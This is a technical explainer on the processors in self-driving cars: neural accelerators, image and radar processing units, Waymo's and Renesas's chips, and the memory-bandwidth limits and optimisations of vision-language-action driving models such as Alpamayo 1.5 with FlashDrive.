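Data centres also reuse weights by processing many images together in a batch, but batching would add too much delay in a car. At 30 frames a second, collecting eight frames from one camera would delay the oldest by 233 milliseconds, more than twice the usual 100-millisecond limit. Batching images that arrive at the same moment from eight cameras would also add delay, because the accelerator would finish them all at about the same time instead of finishing some earlier. Tesla therefore designed the accelerator for a batch size of one, and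 it reuses weights across the many positions within a single image.

### What transformers change

In *ML*, a talk about Google's accelerators, Jouppi (2024) recalls proposing a convolution-only unit for the first one. The idea lasted a day because the sizes of convolutions kept changing. The designers chose a general matrix multiplier instead and gave up the last 10 to 20% of efficiency. Within a couple of years, image recognition was only a small part of Google's workload. Tesla's grid is also a matrix multiplier, but the units and instructions around it suit convolutions.

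Newer driving networks rely heavily on transformers. A transformer turns its input into a sequence of tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that stands for something such as a patch of the camera image or a piece of a word. In a step called attention, the network works out how relevant each token is to each of the others. It multiplies the tokens by weights to produce three matrices, the queries Q, the keys K and the values V, and then computes

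softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the number of entries in each query. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, by taking the exponential of every score and dividing by the sum of the row. Each token's output is then an average of the values, in which the relevant tokens count for more. Networks run several such calculations, called heads, side by side.

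Producing Q, K and V suits a MAC grid well, because it is multiplication by fixed weights. The later steps are different.

**Multiplying two computed matrices.** In QKᵀ, both matrices depend on the current image. Engineers call such numbers activations, and many accelerators have no instruction that multiplies two matrices of them. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin, 2026) examines the software tools for ten accelerators. Five can run a whole transformer block, including the one in Texas Instruments' TDA4VM, a chip for driver assistance. On Renesas's R-Car V4H, another car chip, a separate signal processor computes these products and the softmax. For the other four, the CPU or GPU computes the products. One of the four is the accelerator in Nvidia's Jetson Orin, although Salishev and colleagues attribute its limit to Nvidia's software, not the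 circuits. They worked from documentation and source code and did not run networks on the chips.

If an accelerator lacks an instruction for matrix products, engineers can multiply the matrices cell by cell, which all ten accelerators support, and then sum the results. But the accelerator may then have to write out every individual product before adding them up. For one head of DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer with 197 tokens, it would write 2.5 million numbers instead of 39,000. The accelerator's grid normally avoids this traffic by adding the products in place.

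Salishev and colleagues also show that an accelerator can avoid products of activations altogether, because

ab = ½[(a + b)² − a² − b²],

and an accelerator can compute a square as an activation function. The result is exact, but a block of DeiT-Tiny then needs 61 times as many function evaluations. On a GPU, with each token limited to its 64 most relevant partners or fewer, the rewritten network took only 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as one with ordinary matrix products. An accelerator would probably do much worse. By Salishev and colleagues' figures, the GPU can do about two MACs in the time it takes for one simple function, while Tesla's accelerator has 96 MAC circuits for each lane of its vector unit.

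The vector unit also computes the softmax. A 96 × 96 grid computes the scores for 96 queries and 96 keys, each with 64 entries, in 64 cycles. A vector unit with 96 lanes then needs 96 cycles to calculate the 9,216 exponentials, even if each lane could finish one per cycle. Tesla's vector unit has to run a small program to calculate an exponential.

In *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran six vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on a phone and two small circuit boards. On the phone's Qualcomm accelerator, attention over 1,024 tokens took 2.76 milliseconds, of which softmax took 1.87 and matrix multiplication 0.28. The vector unit has no instruction for the exponentials in softmax, so it approximates each one with six multiplications and six additions, plus some adjustments. In total it needs 33 operations for each score.

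One of the boards carries a Rockchip RK3588, whose matrix unit is called a convolutional neural network accelerator. A second unit looks up softmax values in a built-in table, which should be faster than calculating them. Even so, softmax took 66.5% of the time for attention, compared with 16.9% for matrix multiplication.

In both chips, the matrix unit is often idle because its next task needs the softmax results. A data centre can fill this idle time with work from other users' requests, but a phone or car that handles one request at a time cannot.

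Yang and colleagues did not test car chips, and a driving computer with a stronger vector unit would lose less time. But accelerators commonly combine a matrix unit with a vector unit, and *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) lists examples from Qualcomm, Huawei, AMD and Intel. An accelerator can still be a good choice for running a transformer. At 1,024 tokens, the Qualcomm accelerators ran attention 2.7 to 6.4 times as fast as the GPUs on the same chips. They ran plain matrix multiplication and convolution 6.3 to 11.4 times as fast.

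Some newer models replace part of their attention with "linear" attention, which omits softmax and keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens. On the Qualcomm accelerators it ran at only 0.29 to 0.70 times the speed of the GPU, although in theory it should be faster. The matrix unit needs its second operand in a particular layout. Engineers can put weights in that layout before the network runs, but activations are produced only during the run, so the vector unit has to rearrange them each time. As a result, in a version of linear attention that ran on the matrix unit, the unit was busy only 3.8 to 3.9% of the time.

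The CPU also needs time to hand work to the accelerator, and this delay matters most for small tasks. The 2026 paper *BIDENT* measured matrix multiplication on an Intel laptop chip. In its tests, the accelerator was fastest only for 8-bit matrices with 2,048 rows and columns. The CPU was fastest for small matrices and the GPU for those in between.

The number of attention scores grows with the square of the number of tokens in a sequence. A head has about a million scores with 1,024 tokens and 9.4 million with 3,072. At one byte per score, the scores from four 3,072-token heads would not fit in Tesla's 32 MB memory. Software can compute the scores in small tiles and discard each tile after use, which saves memory but does not reduce the softmax work.

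Some vision-language-action models write text before they output a driving path. A model that writes text also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These took between 6 and 160 KB per token in the models Yang and colleagues tested. At 160 KB, about 200 tokens would fill the 32 MB memory.

Tesla's design depends on using each weight many times. A transformer can do this too while it reads its input, because it multiplies all the tokens by the same weights. When it writes text, however, it produces one token at a time and uses each weight only once per token. A model with two billion one-byte weights does not fit in the on-chip memory, so every token requires reading all the weights from main memory. At 68 billion bytes per second this takes 29 milliseconds, while one accelerator at its peak rate would finish the MACs in 0.1 milliseconds.

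The CPU can therefore sometimes generate text faster than the accelerator. Yang and colleagues tested both on a phone with 4,096 tokens already in memory. With their smallest model, two CPU cores generated 60.5 tokens per second and the accelerator generated 39.9. With another model, the accelerator was faster, at 24.3 tokens per second to the CPU's 10.4. Yang and colleagues found that most of the difference between the two processors came from attention.

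Tesla sent the design of its next chip, AI5, to the factory in April 2026. *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the expected gains over its predecessor as eight to ten times the computing power, about nine times the memory capacity and about five times the memory bandwidth. Because computing power grows more than bandwidth, AI5 will be able to read only about half to two-thirds as many bytes from main memory as its predecessor for each operation it can perform.

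## What do the other co-processors do?

A neural accelerator multiplies numbers already arranged in arrays, but sensors don't supply data in that form. Other units turn the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into arrays, start the networks, draw the displays and send commands towards the brakes. Chip designers try to give each job to hardware that suits its calculations, but they do not all make the same choices.

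### Camera images

Waymo (2026) developed a 17-megapixel camera for the sixth generation of its driverless taxis. Each taxi has 13 cameras, according to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026). If all of them have that resolution and take ten frames a second, the computer receives 2.2 billion raw pixels every second. At an assumed 100 operations per pixel, producing clean pictures before any neural network runs would take about 220 billion operations per second, a quarter of the peak rate of the 16-core server that Lin and colleagues tested.

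An image signal processor (ISP) does this work in a chain of fixed circuits. Each circuit performs one step on a pixel and passes the result to the next, so the chain can take in new pixels on every cycle. This works because the steps are the same for every pixel, most involve only the pixel and its neighbours, and the sensor sends pixels row by row. Most steps need memory for only a few rows, and the ISP doesn't have to fetch an instruction for each operation.

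Waymo designed its own ISP, which ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes from a talk by the company. A step called demosaicing estimates each cell's missing colours from its neighbours. Simple methods leave zigzag patterns and false colours at sharp edges, where some of the neighbours belong to a different object. Waymo wrote its own method to avoid this. The ISP also has to keep detail in very bright and very dark areas at once, for example when headlights shine into the camera at night or the car leaves a tunnel.

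The ISP combines successive frames to reduce noise. Random noise falls with the square root of the number of frames, so averaging four frames halves it. But the car moves between frames, so the chip has to align them first, and using more frames adds delay.

The ISP then stores the picture at several sizes and compresses it to save memory bandwidth. Another step crops windows at whatever scale a network needs. This lets a network that reads a distant traffic light process one small patch at full resolution instead of all 17 million pixels.

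These steps overlap in time, so the finished picture is only a few hundred rows behind the sensor. The sensor probably has a little over 3,000 rows, which makes the delay about a tenth of a frame. In Yu and colleagues' shuttles, by contrast, this stage accounted for much of the total delay.

### Radar signals

A typical car radar sends out a series of radio signals, called chirps, that rise steadily in frequency. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has reached a higher frequency. The difference f between the two is proportional to the distance R:

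f = 2RB / (cT),

where B is the range of frequencies the chirp covers, T is its duration and c is the speed of light. If a chirp covers 300 megahertz in 50 microseconds, an object 50 metres away produces a difference of 2 megahertz, and an object at 60 metres produces 2.4.

The echoes from all objects arrive mixed together. A Fourier transform separates them into frequencies, which correspond to distances. The same calculation across successive chirps gives each object's speed, and across several antennas it gives the direction.

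Calculated directly, a transform of 512 samples takes 512 × 512 = 262,144 multiplications. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) reuses partial results and needs only

(512 / 2) × log₂ 512 = 2,304 multiplications.

A grid of multiply-accumulate circuits is poorly suited to the FFT, which combines numbers in pairs and changes the distance in memory between the two numbers at every stage. The grid could do the direct calculation instead, but that takes 114 times as much arithmetic. The range of the signal is also a problem, because the echo of a nearby truck can be a thousand times as strong as that of a distant pedestrian, and the grid's 8-bit numbers have only 256 levels.

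The digital signal processor (DSP) traditionally does this job. It is a small programmable core that multiplies and adds in one instruction and can step through memory in the order an FFT requires. Waymo's sensor chip has no DSPs, partly because programming them takes special skills, according to ServeTheHome. It runs the radar transforms on two GPUs instead. By contrast, Texas Instruments (2025) based the neural accelerators in its newest driving chips on its own DSP design.

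### Lidar points and motion between frames

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. The light travels to an object and back, so each nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 centimetres of distance. The processor has to find the exact moment of the reflection in the recorded signal and convert it into a point in space. It also has to correct for the car's own movement during the scan, which can amount to a few metres at motorway speed.

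Every lidar point needs the same few calculations, which suits a GPU. The number of points varies from scene to scene, though, and points that are close together in space can be far apart in memory. A GPU can handle this because each of its many threads can read and write at its own addresses. Waymo processes lidar data on the same two GPUs as radar data. The output includes views from the car and from above, with maps of distance and reflection strength. These are regular grids, which a neural accelerator can take as input. Some radar and lidar data goes straight to the main computer over a separate link, so that it does not use bandwidth the networks need.

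Optical flow is the movement of each pixel from one frame to the next, and it helps to show which objects are moving and how fast the car is approaching them. One way to calculate it is to take a small block of pixels and look for the best match in the next frame. With blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and a search of up to 16 pixels in every direction, the number of subtractions per pixel is

33 × 33 × 8 × 8 = 69,696.

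For a two-megapixel camera at 30 frames a second, that is 4.2 trillion subtractions per second. Practical methods need far fewer, because neighbouring blocks share most of their subtractions and the search can start on a scaled-down picture. They still do a great deal of simple arithmetic on short numbers in a fixed pattern. A dedicated circuit can do this without multipliers, which make up nearly all of a neural accelerator's grid.

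Stereo vision involves a similar search, but between images from two cameras instead of two moments. The specification of the R-Car V3H, an earlier camera chip from the Japanese company Renesas, lists fixed hardware for optical flow, stereo vision and object classification. The chip delivered five times the vision performance of its predecessor at 0.3 watts, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Renesas R-Car V3H drives automotive front cameras for level 3/4 autonomous vehicles* (2018).

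### Displays, coordination and control

GPUs also draw the car's displays. Each pixel needs the same kind of calculation, but the amount depends on the picture, so the hardware has to be programmable. A modern dashboard can keep a GPU busy. In a demonstration for the CES 2026 trade show, Renesas connected one chip to eight cameras and up to eight displays. Sharing a GPU raises a safety problem, because a film for the passengers must not delay a warning for the driver. Semiconductor Engineering's *Redefining The Role Of The GPU In Next-Generation Vehicles* describes the remedy as virtualisation, which makes one GPU behave like several separate ones.

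CPU cores handle work that follows no regular pattern. A core may start a network and then check whether a sensor has stopped responding. Waymo groups the tasks outside its neural networks under orchestration, data movement and logging. To move data, a CPU core usually writes a short description of the transfer, and a small circuit called a direct memory access (DMA) engine copies the bytes while the core does something else. Logging means compressing records of the drive and writing them to storage. It goes through the operating system, which only a general-purpose core can run.

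Waymo chose AMD processors for some of this work in December 2026. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Waymo taps AMD chips for autonomous driving compute* that AMD's x86 processors, the type found in most PCs, will support perception, planning and real-time vehicle control. The companies did not say how many cars will use them.

Real-time cores run the control programs. A program that corrects the steering may need only a few thousand instructions, but it has to run every few milliseconds without fail. A large CPU core is fast on average, but its speed depends on what is in its caches. Real-time cores are simpler, usually with a small private memory that has a constant access time, and they respond to signals within a predictable number of cycles. They often work in lockstep pairs, and a circuit compares the two cores' results.

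### Waymo's sensor chip

Waymo combines all these kinds of hardware. In August 2026 it revealed a custom 5-nanometre chip that processes raw camera, lidar and radar data. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026) reports that each car has two of these chips, which can stand in for each other, and that they handle data from 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. They work alongside CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators from suppliers including AMD and Nvidia.

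According to ServeTheHome, each chip has 208 square millimetres of silicon and draws less than 75 watts. Waymo designed the ISP, the image compression and a neural accelerator called the carTPU, and bought the designs of the two GPUs and the memory controllers. The carTPU has two cores with 16 processing elements each. Each element has 2 MB of memory, for a total of 64 MB, twice as much as one accelerator in Tesla's 2019 chip has.

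The carTPU combines the camera, lidar and radar data into embeddings, lists of numbers that describe the car's surroundings. One instruction keeps it busy for about a thousand cycles, and it has no caches or branches. A compiler plans every movement of data before the network is installed in the car, so the timing is far more predictable than on a CPU. However, the size of every array has to be fixed in advance, so a network that handles a varying number of objects, for example, has to reserve space for the largest number it may meet.

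Published figures for the chip's speed differ. Waymo says its custom chips alone deliver over 1,000 TOPS. ServeTheHome, which warned that its live coverage of the talk might contain mistakes, gives 160 TOPS for the carTPU on 8-bit numbers, so two chips would reach 320. Waymo's figure may include other units or count operations on shorter numbers, but neither Waymo nor ServeTheHome explains the difference.

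The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* objects to another comparison. Bloomberg had put Waymo level with Nvidia's latest driving systems based on the 1,000 TOPS, although Waymo's chip does only part of the job and Nvidia's systems do all of it. The objection is correct, but the article goes too far in describing the inference engine that combines the sensor data as separate from the chip, since the Hot Chips talk placed both on the same silicon. The chip does not choose the car's path, however, and the large vision-language model in Waymo's system handles tasks that can tolerate more delay.

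### Renesas's R-Car X5H

Waymo builds its computer for one driving system, while Renesas offers its R-Car X5H chip to any carmaker. One chip can run driver assistance, the displays and the gateway between the car's networks. Renesas announced it in November 2024, with production planned for the second half of 2027, and was shipping samples by December 2025.

The chip has 32 Arm Cortex-A720AE cores for applications and six Cortex-R52 real-time cores, each a lockstep pair. Renesas rates the application cores at a total of over 1,000,000 DMIPS, a measure based on a small integer benchmark, and the real-time cores at over 60,000. By this measure, a real-time core is about a third as fast as an application core. In *First R-Car Gen 5 SoC Optimizes Software-Defined Automotive Computing Design*, Bhan (2024), a Renesas executive, writes that the neural accelerator is for driver assistance and the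 GPU is for the displays.

Renesas gives "up to 400 TOPS" for neural networks, but Mouser's *Renesas Electronics R-Car X5H SoC* (2024), a distributor's page, describes these as "sparse TOPS" from the accelerator and the DSPs combined. Sparse ratings usually count multiplications by zero that the hardware skips. If this rating assumes that half of the weights are zero, a network without zeros could reach at most 200 TOPS. The GPU's rating of 4 trillion floating-point operations per second is also an "equivalent" figure, which Renesas derived from a graphics benchmark.

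Renesas's announcements do not list the fixed vision units. Electronic Design's *Chiplets Extend Automotive SoC AI and GPU Capability* (2024), based on an interview with a Renesas director, names an ISP, an optical-flow unit and general-purpose DSP cores.

A carmaker can reserve cores, memory and connections for a critical function such as braking, and circuits on the chip keep other programs from using them. Renesas (2026) also divides the chip into more than 90 areas with separately controlled power. This weakens one argument against dedicated units, because an idle unit that can be switched off takes up space on the chip but uses almost no electricity.

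Carmakers that need more computing power can add a second piece of silicon, called a chiplet, in the same package. Renesas expects an extra neural accelerator to multiply AI performance by three to four or more. In tests, the link between the two pieces carried 51.2 billion bytes per second, which is slower than the main memory of Tesla's 2019 chip. Running a separate network on each piece therefore probably works better than splitting one network between them.

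### Dedicated or programmable hardware

A circuit that does only one job wastes little energy on anything else. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* cites the 2018 Turing lecture by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson, who said that Google's first neural accelerator ran networks 29 times as fast as a CPU, with 80 times the energy efficiency. The gain over a GPU is smaller and less certain. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the GPU used slightly less energy per frame for detection than the estimate for a dedicated chip. Texas Instruments, which sells chips with a variety of processing units, argues that they use less power than chips that rely mainly on GPUs, but it gives no measurements.

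The argument for programmable hardware is that cars stay in use for many years while neural network designs change. A car sold with an X5H in 2029 may still be on the road in 2044, 20 years after Renesas announced the chip. Waymo's networks went from convolutions in 2013 to transformers and then, by 2024, to large foundation models for perception and planning. An accelerator for convolutions runs transformers less efficiently, while a GPU can run almost any new operation at reasonable speed once someone has written a program for it.

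Some co-processors are more at risk of falling out of use than others. The mathematics of the Fourier transform will not change, and a camera with colour filters will always need demosaicing. Optical flow units are more at risk, because an end-to-end network that takes in several frames can learn about motion by itself and leave them idle. Neural networks now routinely handle object classification, which had its own circuit in the V3H.

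Tesla and Nvidia argued about this in 2019. Tesla designed its chip for its own neural networks, and nearly all of its computer's 144 TOPS came from the neural accelerators. Csongor replied for Nvidia in *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers* that the fair comparison was with Nvidia's 320 TOPS Pegasus computer rather than its single Xavier chip, which Nvidia sold for driver assistance. Each half of Pegasus combined a 30 TOPS Xavier with a separate GPU for a total of 160 TOPS, so the GPUs supplied about four-fifths of the speed. Csongor also stressed that Nvidia's platform was open to the whole industry. Xavier had neural accelerators too, and Tesla's chip had a small GPU, so the companies disagreed mainly about how much of the computing each type of processor should do.

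Waymo made its own hardware for the early stages, where it also designs the sensors and networks, and buys general-purpose chips for much of the rest. Even its custom chip contains two GPUs, and Waymo designed the carTPU to run both sparse convolutions and dense transformers.

Several Chinese carmakers have also begun to design their own chips. Liu (2026), in *Smart-driving chips*, lists Li Auto's Mach M100, with 1,280 TOPS, and BYD's Xuanji A3, three of which deliver more than 2,100 TOPS. Nio also has its own chip, and Xpeng is developing one. The carmakers say they want more control over the hardware and less reliance on Nvidia and the Chinese supplier Horizon Robotics. Li Auto reports that its chip reaches 82% utilisation, close to Tesla's 2019 target of 80%, though the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which network the chip ran.

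Independence from suppliers does not depend on efficiency, since a carmaker could also design its own programmable chip. But dedicated hardware is less risky for a company that designs both the chip and the networks, because it can limit the networks to operations the chip runs well. Nvidia and Renesas have to serve customers whose networks they do not control.

Tesla outgrew its 2019 computer despite owning the design. The computer lacked computing power, so a programmable chip with the same speed and memory would also have fallen short.

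## How much arithmetic and memory do current driving models need?

Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that Nvidia has published, has about ten billion weights, 200 times as many as the detector in the 2018 system. It takes in video from several cameras, writes a short text about the traffic, and outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Computing one path takes 0.7 seconds on a powerful workstation GPU and almost four seconds on an embedded board. Much of that time is spent reading weights from main memory, so a chip with more TOPS may be barely faster.

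### Size, speed and driving scores

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed public driving models on an idle workstation GPU, the Nvidia RTX A6000, in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*. The scores in the table come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded street scenes and combines safety, comfort and progress into a score from 0 to 100.

| Model | Type | Time per plan (ms) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
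| TransFuser | End-to-end network | 69 | 83.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | End-to-end network | 85 | 88.1 |
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion weights | Vision-language-action | 513 | 90.4 |
| AutoVLA, 3 billion weights | Vision-language-action | 1,249 | 89.4 |
| Curious-VLA, 3 billion weights | Vision-language-action | 4,067 | 89.8 |
| DriveVA, 5 billion weights | World-action | 947 | 91.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, 10 billion weights | Vision-language-action | 959 | – |

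A world-action model such as DriveVA learns to predict how the camera picture will change and uses what it has learned to plan the car's path. It scores three points higher than DiffusionDrive but takes 11 times as long.

NAVSIM scores paths against recordings, so a model loses no points for a late answer. In a driving simulator, Huang and colleagues gave a leading model a deadline shorter than its computing time, and it collided on 80 to 90% of routes. They also tested models on a full-size vehicle, where the two with the highest scores were too slow for the control loop and neither completed a trip.

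The number of weights in a model is a poor guide to its speed. Alpamayo 1.5 is three times the size of Curious-VLA but took less than a quarter of the time. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the same in *VLA-HWBench* with 18 robot models on the Jetson AGX Thor, an Nvidia board for robots and development. Differences in size explained only 9% of the variation in delay. A model with 3.8 billion weights was 53 times slower than one with 3.1 billion because it wrote out each movement as decimal digits, 208 tokens in a row, and each token required another pass through the whole network.

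### The latency bound

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, estimate the shortest possible delay from two properties of the chip, its arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth. They divide the model into blocks and add up

T = Σ max(operations / arithmetic rate, bytes / memory bandwidth).

The formula uses the larger of the two times for each block because a chip can calculate and load data simultaneously, so the slower activity determines how long the block takes. T is a lower bound because the formula uses peak rates for both activities.

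Take a model with 10 billion one-byte weights on the Jetson AGX Thor. According to Xu and colleagues, the board can perform 517 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 273 billion bytes (273 GB) per second from main memory. Writing one token takes one read of every weight and 10 billion MACs, or 20 billion operations:

- arithmetic: 20 billion / 517 trillion = 0.04 ms
- reading the weights: 10 billion / 273 billion = 37 ms

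The bound is 37 ms, and the arithmetic circuits are idle for 99.9% of that time. A chip with twice the TOPS and the same memory would still need 37 ms.

The balance changes when the model reads its input, a stage that engineers call prefill, because one read of the weights then serves all the input tokens. With 3,000 tokens the arithmetic takes 116 ms and loading the weights still takes 37 ms, so here a chip with more TOPS would be faster. The two times are equal at

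517 trillion / (2 × 273 billion) ≈ 950 tokens.

The threshold is the same for 4-bit and 16-bit numbers, because on this board halving the number of bits also doubles the arithmetic rate. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (Waseem and Hassan, 2026) describes the same division between a long prefill, which can approach the arithmetic limit, and token-by-token writing, which is limited by memory.

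Many driving models compute the path by denoising. They start from random points and refine them over several steps, each a full pass through a separate, smaller network. A path has only a few dozen points, so these passes, too, are limited by memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues calculated that memory bandwidth limits the denoising network of a robot model called π0 on every GPU they considered, including data-centre GPUs. On the Thor board, it limits the other stages as well. They estimate that an enlarged version with 9.1 billion weights could run at most 3.9 times a second on that board, even though it writes no text.

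### Why TOPS alone predicts little

In *Characterizing VLA Models*, Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026) ran a robot model with seven billion weights on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin and its successor, the AGX Thor. By their figures, the Thor has five times the arithmetic rate but only 1.3 times the memory bandwidth (273 GB per second, up from 203). The model ran 1.4 times faster on the Thor. It spent about three-quarters of its time generating tokens.

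Huang and Gao (2026), in *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*, trained a model to steer a rover to a landing module and calculated its latency bound on a desktop GPU and an embedded board.

| | Desktop GPU (RTX 5090) | Jetson AGX Thor |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 210 | 250 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,792 | 273 |
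| Latency bound (ms) | 108 | 340 |
| Limit | Arithmetic | Memory |

The Thor board has the higher arithmetic rate, but its time bound is three times as long. At 273 GB per second, it can move about 93 GB in 340 ms. The core language model has four billion weights, which take up 8 GB at 16 bits each, and the system needs only one pass through it per plan. Most of the traffic must therefore be intermediate results, so a bound that counts only the weights can be far too low. Huang and Gao ran the model only on the desktop GPU, where the language model took 183 ms.

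Ratings for the same board also differ widely with the number format. Xu and colleagues rate the Thor board at 258 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 517 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 1,035 trillion with 4-bit numbers, but only 8.1 trillion with 32-bit numbers. Vishwanathan and colleagues use 500 trillion for 16-bit numbers, nearly twice Xu and colleagues' figure. They may also overstate the Orin board's rate, which they put at 100 trillion. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) gives 43 trillion. The Thor's arithmetic rate is five to six times the Orin's on either set of figures, so Vishwanathan and colleagues' conclusion still holds.

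How close a real system comes to the bound depends on its software. Jiang and colleagues checked their formula against a version of π0 that other engineers had carefully tuned for a desktop GPU. With three cameras, the bound was 30.4 ms and the measured time was 36.8 ms. Ordinary software runs much further from the bound. On a data-centre GPU, Waseem and Hassan measured 9.6 ms per token for a model whose weights the GPU could read in 3.7 ms. The time fell to 5.7 ms after a compiler merged many small steps.

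The bound is therefore better for ruling out a design than for approving one, and Waseem and Hassan recommend using it to rule designs out. If a chip cannot read the necessary weights in the time allowed, even at 4 bits each, faster software will not help, and engineers have to remove weights or passes.

### Sixteen tokens of reasoning

Alpamayo 1.5 writes a text of about 16 tokens on average before it plans. The text follows a fixed pattern that covers the car's own motion, nearby obstacles and the intended manoeuvre. The table shows the minimum time, in milliseconds, to write such a text with a model of 10 billion weights on a chip that reads 273 GB per second.

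| Bits per weight | One token | 16 tokens, one at a time | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 | 1,170 | 220 |
| 8 | 37 | 590 | 110 |
| 4 | 18 | 290 | 55 |

Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8, a form of quantisation, halves the time needed to write the output one token at a time, but this still takes almost three times the usual 100 ms limit.

The last column shows the effect of drafting, also called speculative decoding. A small network proposes several tokens at once. The large model then checks them all in a single pass, reading its weights only once, and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network to draft eight tokens at a time for Alpamayo 1.5. The large model accepted 5.6 of them on average, so 16 tokens need about three passes. Drafting works well here because the traffic scene and the fixed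 pattern leave few choices for the next word. With drafts of 16 tokens, the model accepted about eight, but the extra drafting and checking cancelled the gain.

Ten billion weights is a slight overestimate of what each token needs. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the previous version, Alpamayo-R1, has about 8.2 billion weights in the language model, 2.3 billion in the network that computes the path and 0.6 billion in the image encoder. Only the language model runs for each token, which reduces the minimum time per token to 30 ms at 8 bits and 15 ms at 4 bits. One denoising step reads the path network's 2.3 billion weights, which takes 17 ms at 16 bits, so eight steps need at least 134 ms.

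The bound also helps reconcile two published figures that seem to conflict. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a delay of 99 ms from input to path on an RTX 6000 Pro workstation GPU, and a road test in city traffic without human intervention. Li and colleagues measured 717 ms for Alpamayo 1.5 on the same type of GPU. That GPU's memory delivers about 1,800 GB per second, so reading 8.2 billion 16-bit weights takes about 9 ms, and generating 16 tokens one at a time takes at least 146 ms. The 99 ms result therefore cannot come from the full-size model writing a text of that length one token at a time at 16 bits. Nvidia must have used a smaller network, fewer bits per weight, a shorter text or a method that needs fewer passes.

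### FlashDrive, stage by stage

Li and colleagues reduced the 717 ms to 151 ms in August 2026 with a set of changes they call FlashDrive. The table gives the time for each stage in milliseconds, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Version | Encode images | Read input | Write reasoning | Compute path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0 | 165.3 | 271.7 | 192.9 | 716.9 |
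| Merged GPU programs | 40.5 | 188.3 | 170.6 | 113.9 | 513.3 |
| Three shortcuts | 12.1 | 58.9 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 176.0 |
| Quantisation | 12.0 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 46.9 | 151.4 |

The first saving, 204 ms, came from software alone, without changing the model's calculation. A model runs as hundreds of small GPU programs, which the CPU normally launches one by one while the GPU waits. Li and colleagues recorded the whole sequence so that the GPU can replay it after a single launch, and they merged some of the small programs.

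**Frame reuse.** For each plan, the model looks at four frames from each of four cameras. Only one frame per camera is new by the next plan, yet the original model processes all 16 again. FlashDrive stores the results for the older frames and processes only the new ones, which saved 158 ms. The stored results differ slightly from fresh ones because the model computed them alongside a different set of frames. This raised the average distance between the planned and recorded paths from 1.72 to 2.04 metres. Li and colleagues then retrained only the network that computes the path, and the error fell to 1.73 metres. Retraining the language model instead raised it to 4.69 metres.

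**Drafted reasoning.** Writing the text took 58 ms instead of 171 ms.

The model refines its path in eight denoising steps. The early steps set the path's broad shape, such as the choice of lane, and the last ones make it physically plausible. In between, the correction hardly changes from one step to the next, so FlashDrive reuses the previous correction for four of the eight steps, which saved 63 ms.

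**Quantisation.** Li and colleagues stored the language model's weights in 4 bits to reduce memory traffic, and used 8-bit numbers for the intermediate results to speed up the arithmetic of reading the input. They left the path network at 16 bits because its output is the most sensitive to rounding. The change saved only 25 ms, since using fewer bits shortens only the part of the time that depends on them. By then the text needed about three passes, and reading the weights for them takes roughly 27 ms at 16 bits, less than half of the 57.5 ms that this stage took.

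The three shortcuts saved a total of 332 ms when Li and colleagues tested them separately and 337 ms when they tested them together. The totals are close because the shortcuts act mainly on different stages. Published savings from several methods cannot simply be added, however. Waseem and Hassan saved 74 ms on one GPU by removing three-quarters of the image tokens from a robot model, but only 34 ms after a compiler had already made the same stage faster.

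FlashDrive had a small, mixed effect on accuracy. The error of a single planned path fell from 1.71 to 1.57 metres. When the model proposed six paths and only the best counted, the error rose from 0.77 to 0.84 metres. Li and colleagues also tested the model with and without FlashDrive in a simulator, on 100 recorded situations. With FlashDrive, the collision rate fell from 19 to 15% and the rate of leaving the road from 41 to 32%, while driving in the wrong lane rose from 45 to 51%. With only 100 situations, differences of this size could be chance. There is no sign in the simulation that the shortcuts make driving much worse, but the original model did so badly that the result is weak evidence of safety for either version.

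On the Jetson AGX Thor, the original model took 3,770 ms and FlashDrive took 944 ms. A car at 100 km/h covers 26 metres in 944 ms. With six proposed paths, which give a later planning stage some choice, the original model took 14,597 ms and FlashDrive took 1,523 ms.

Reading the weights accounts for only about 130 of the 944 ms. That covers three passes through the language model at 4 bits, one more to read the input, and four denoising steps, all at 273 GB per second. The rest is probably arithmetic, traffic from intermediate results, and software that uses the board poorly. Xu and colleagues found that software for robot models also used the same board poorly. Even after optimisation, image encoding and long prefills reached only 6 to 42% of the speed that the hardware allows.

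### Drafting the path

Drafting can also speed up denoising. *Trailblazer-F* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) applied it to two world-action models, SimWAM and DriveWAM, which each refine a path of eight points in ten steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the models normally run the steps in order.

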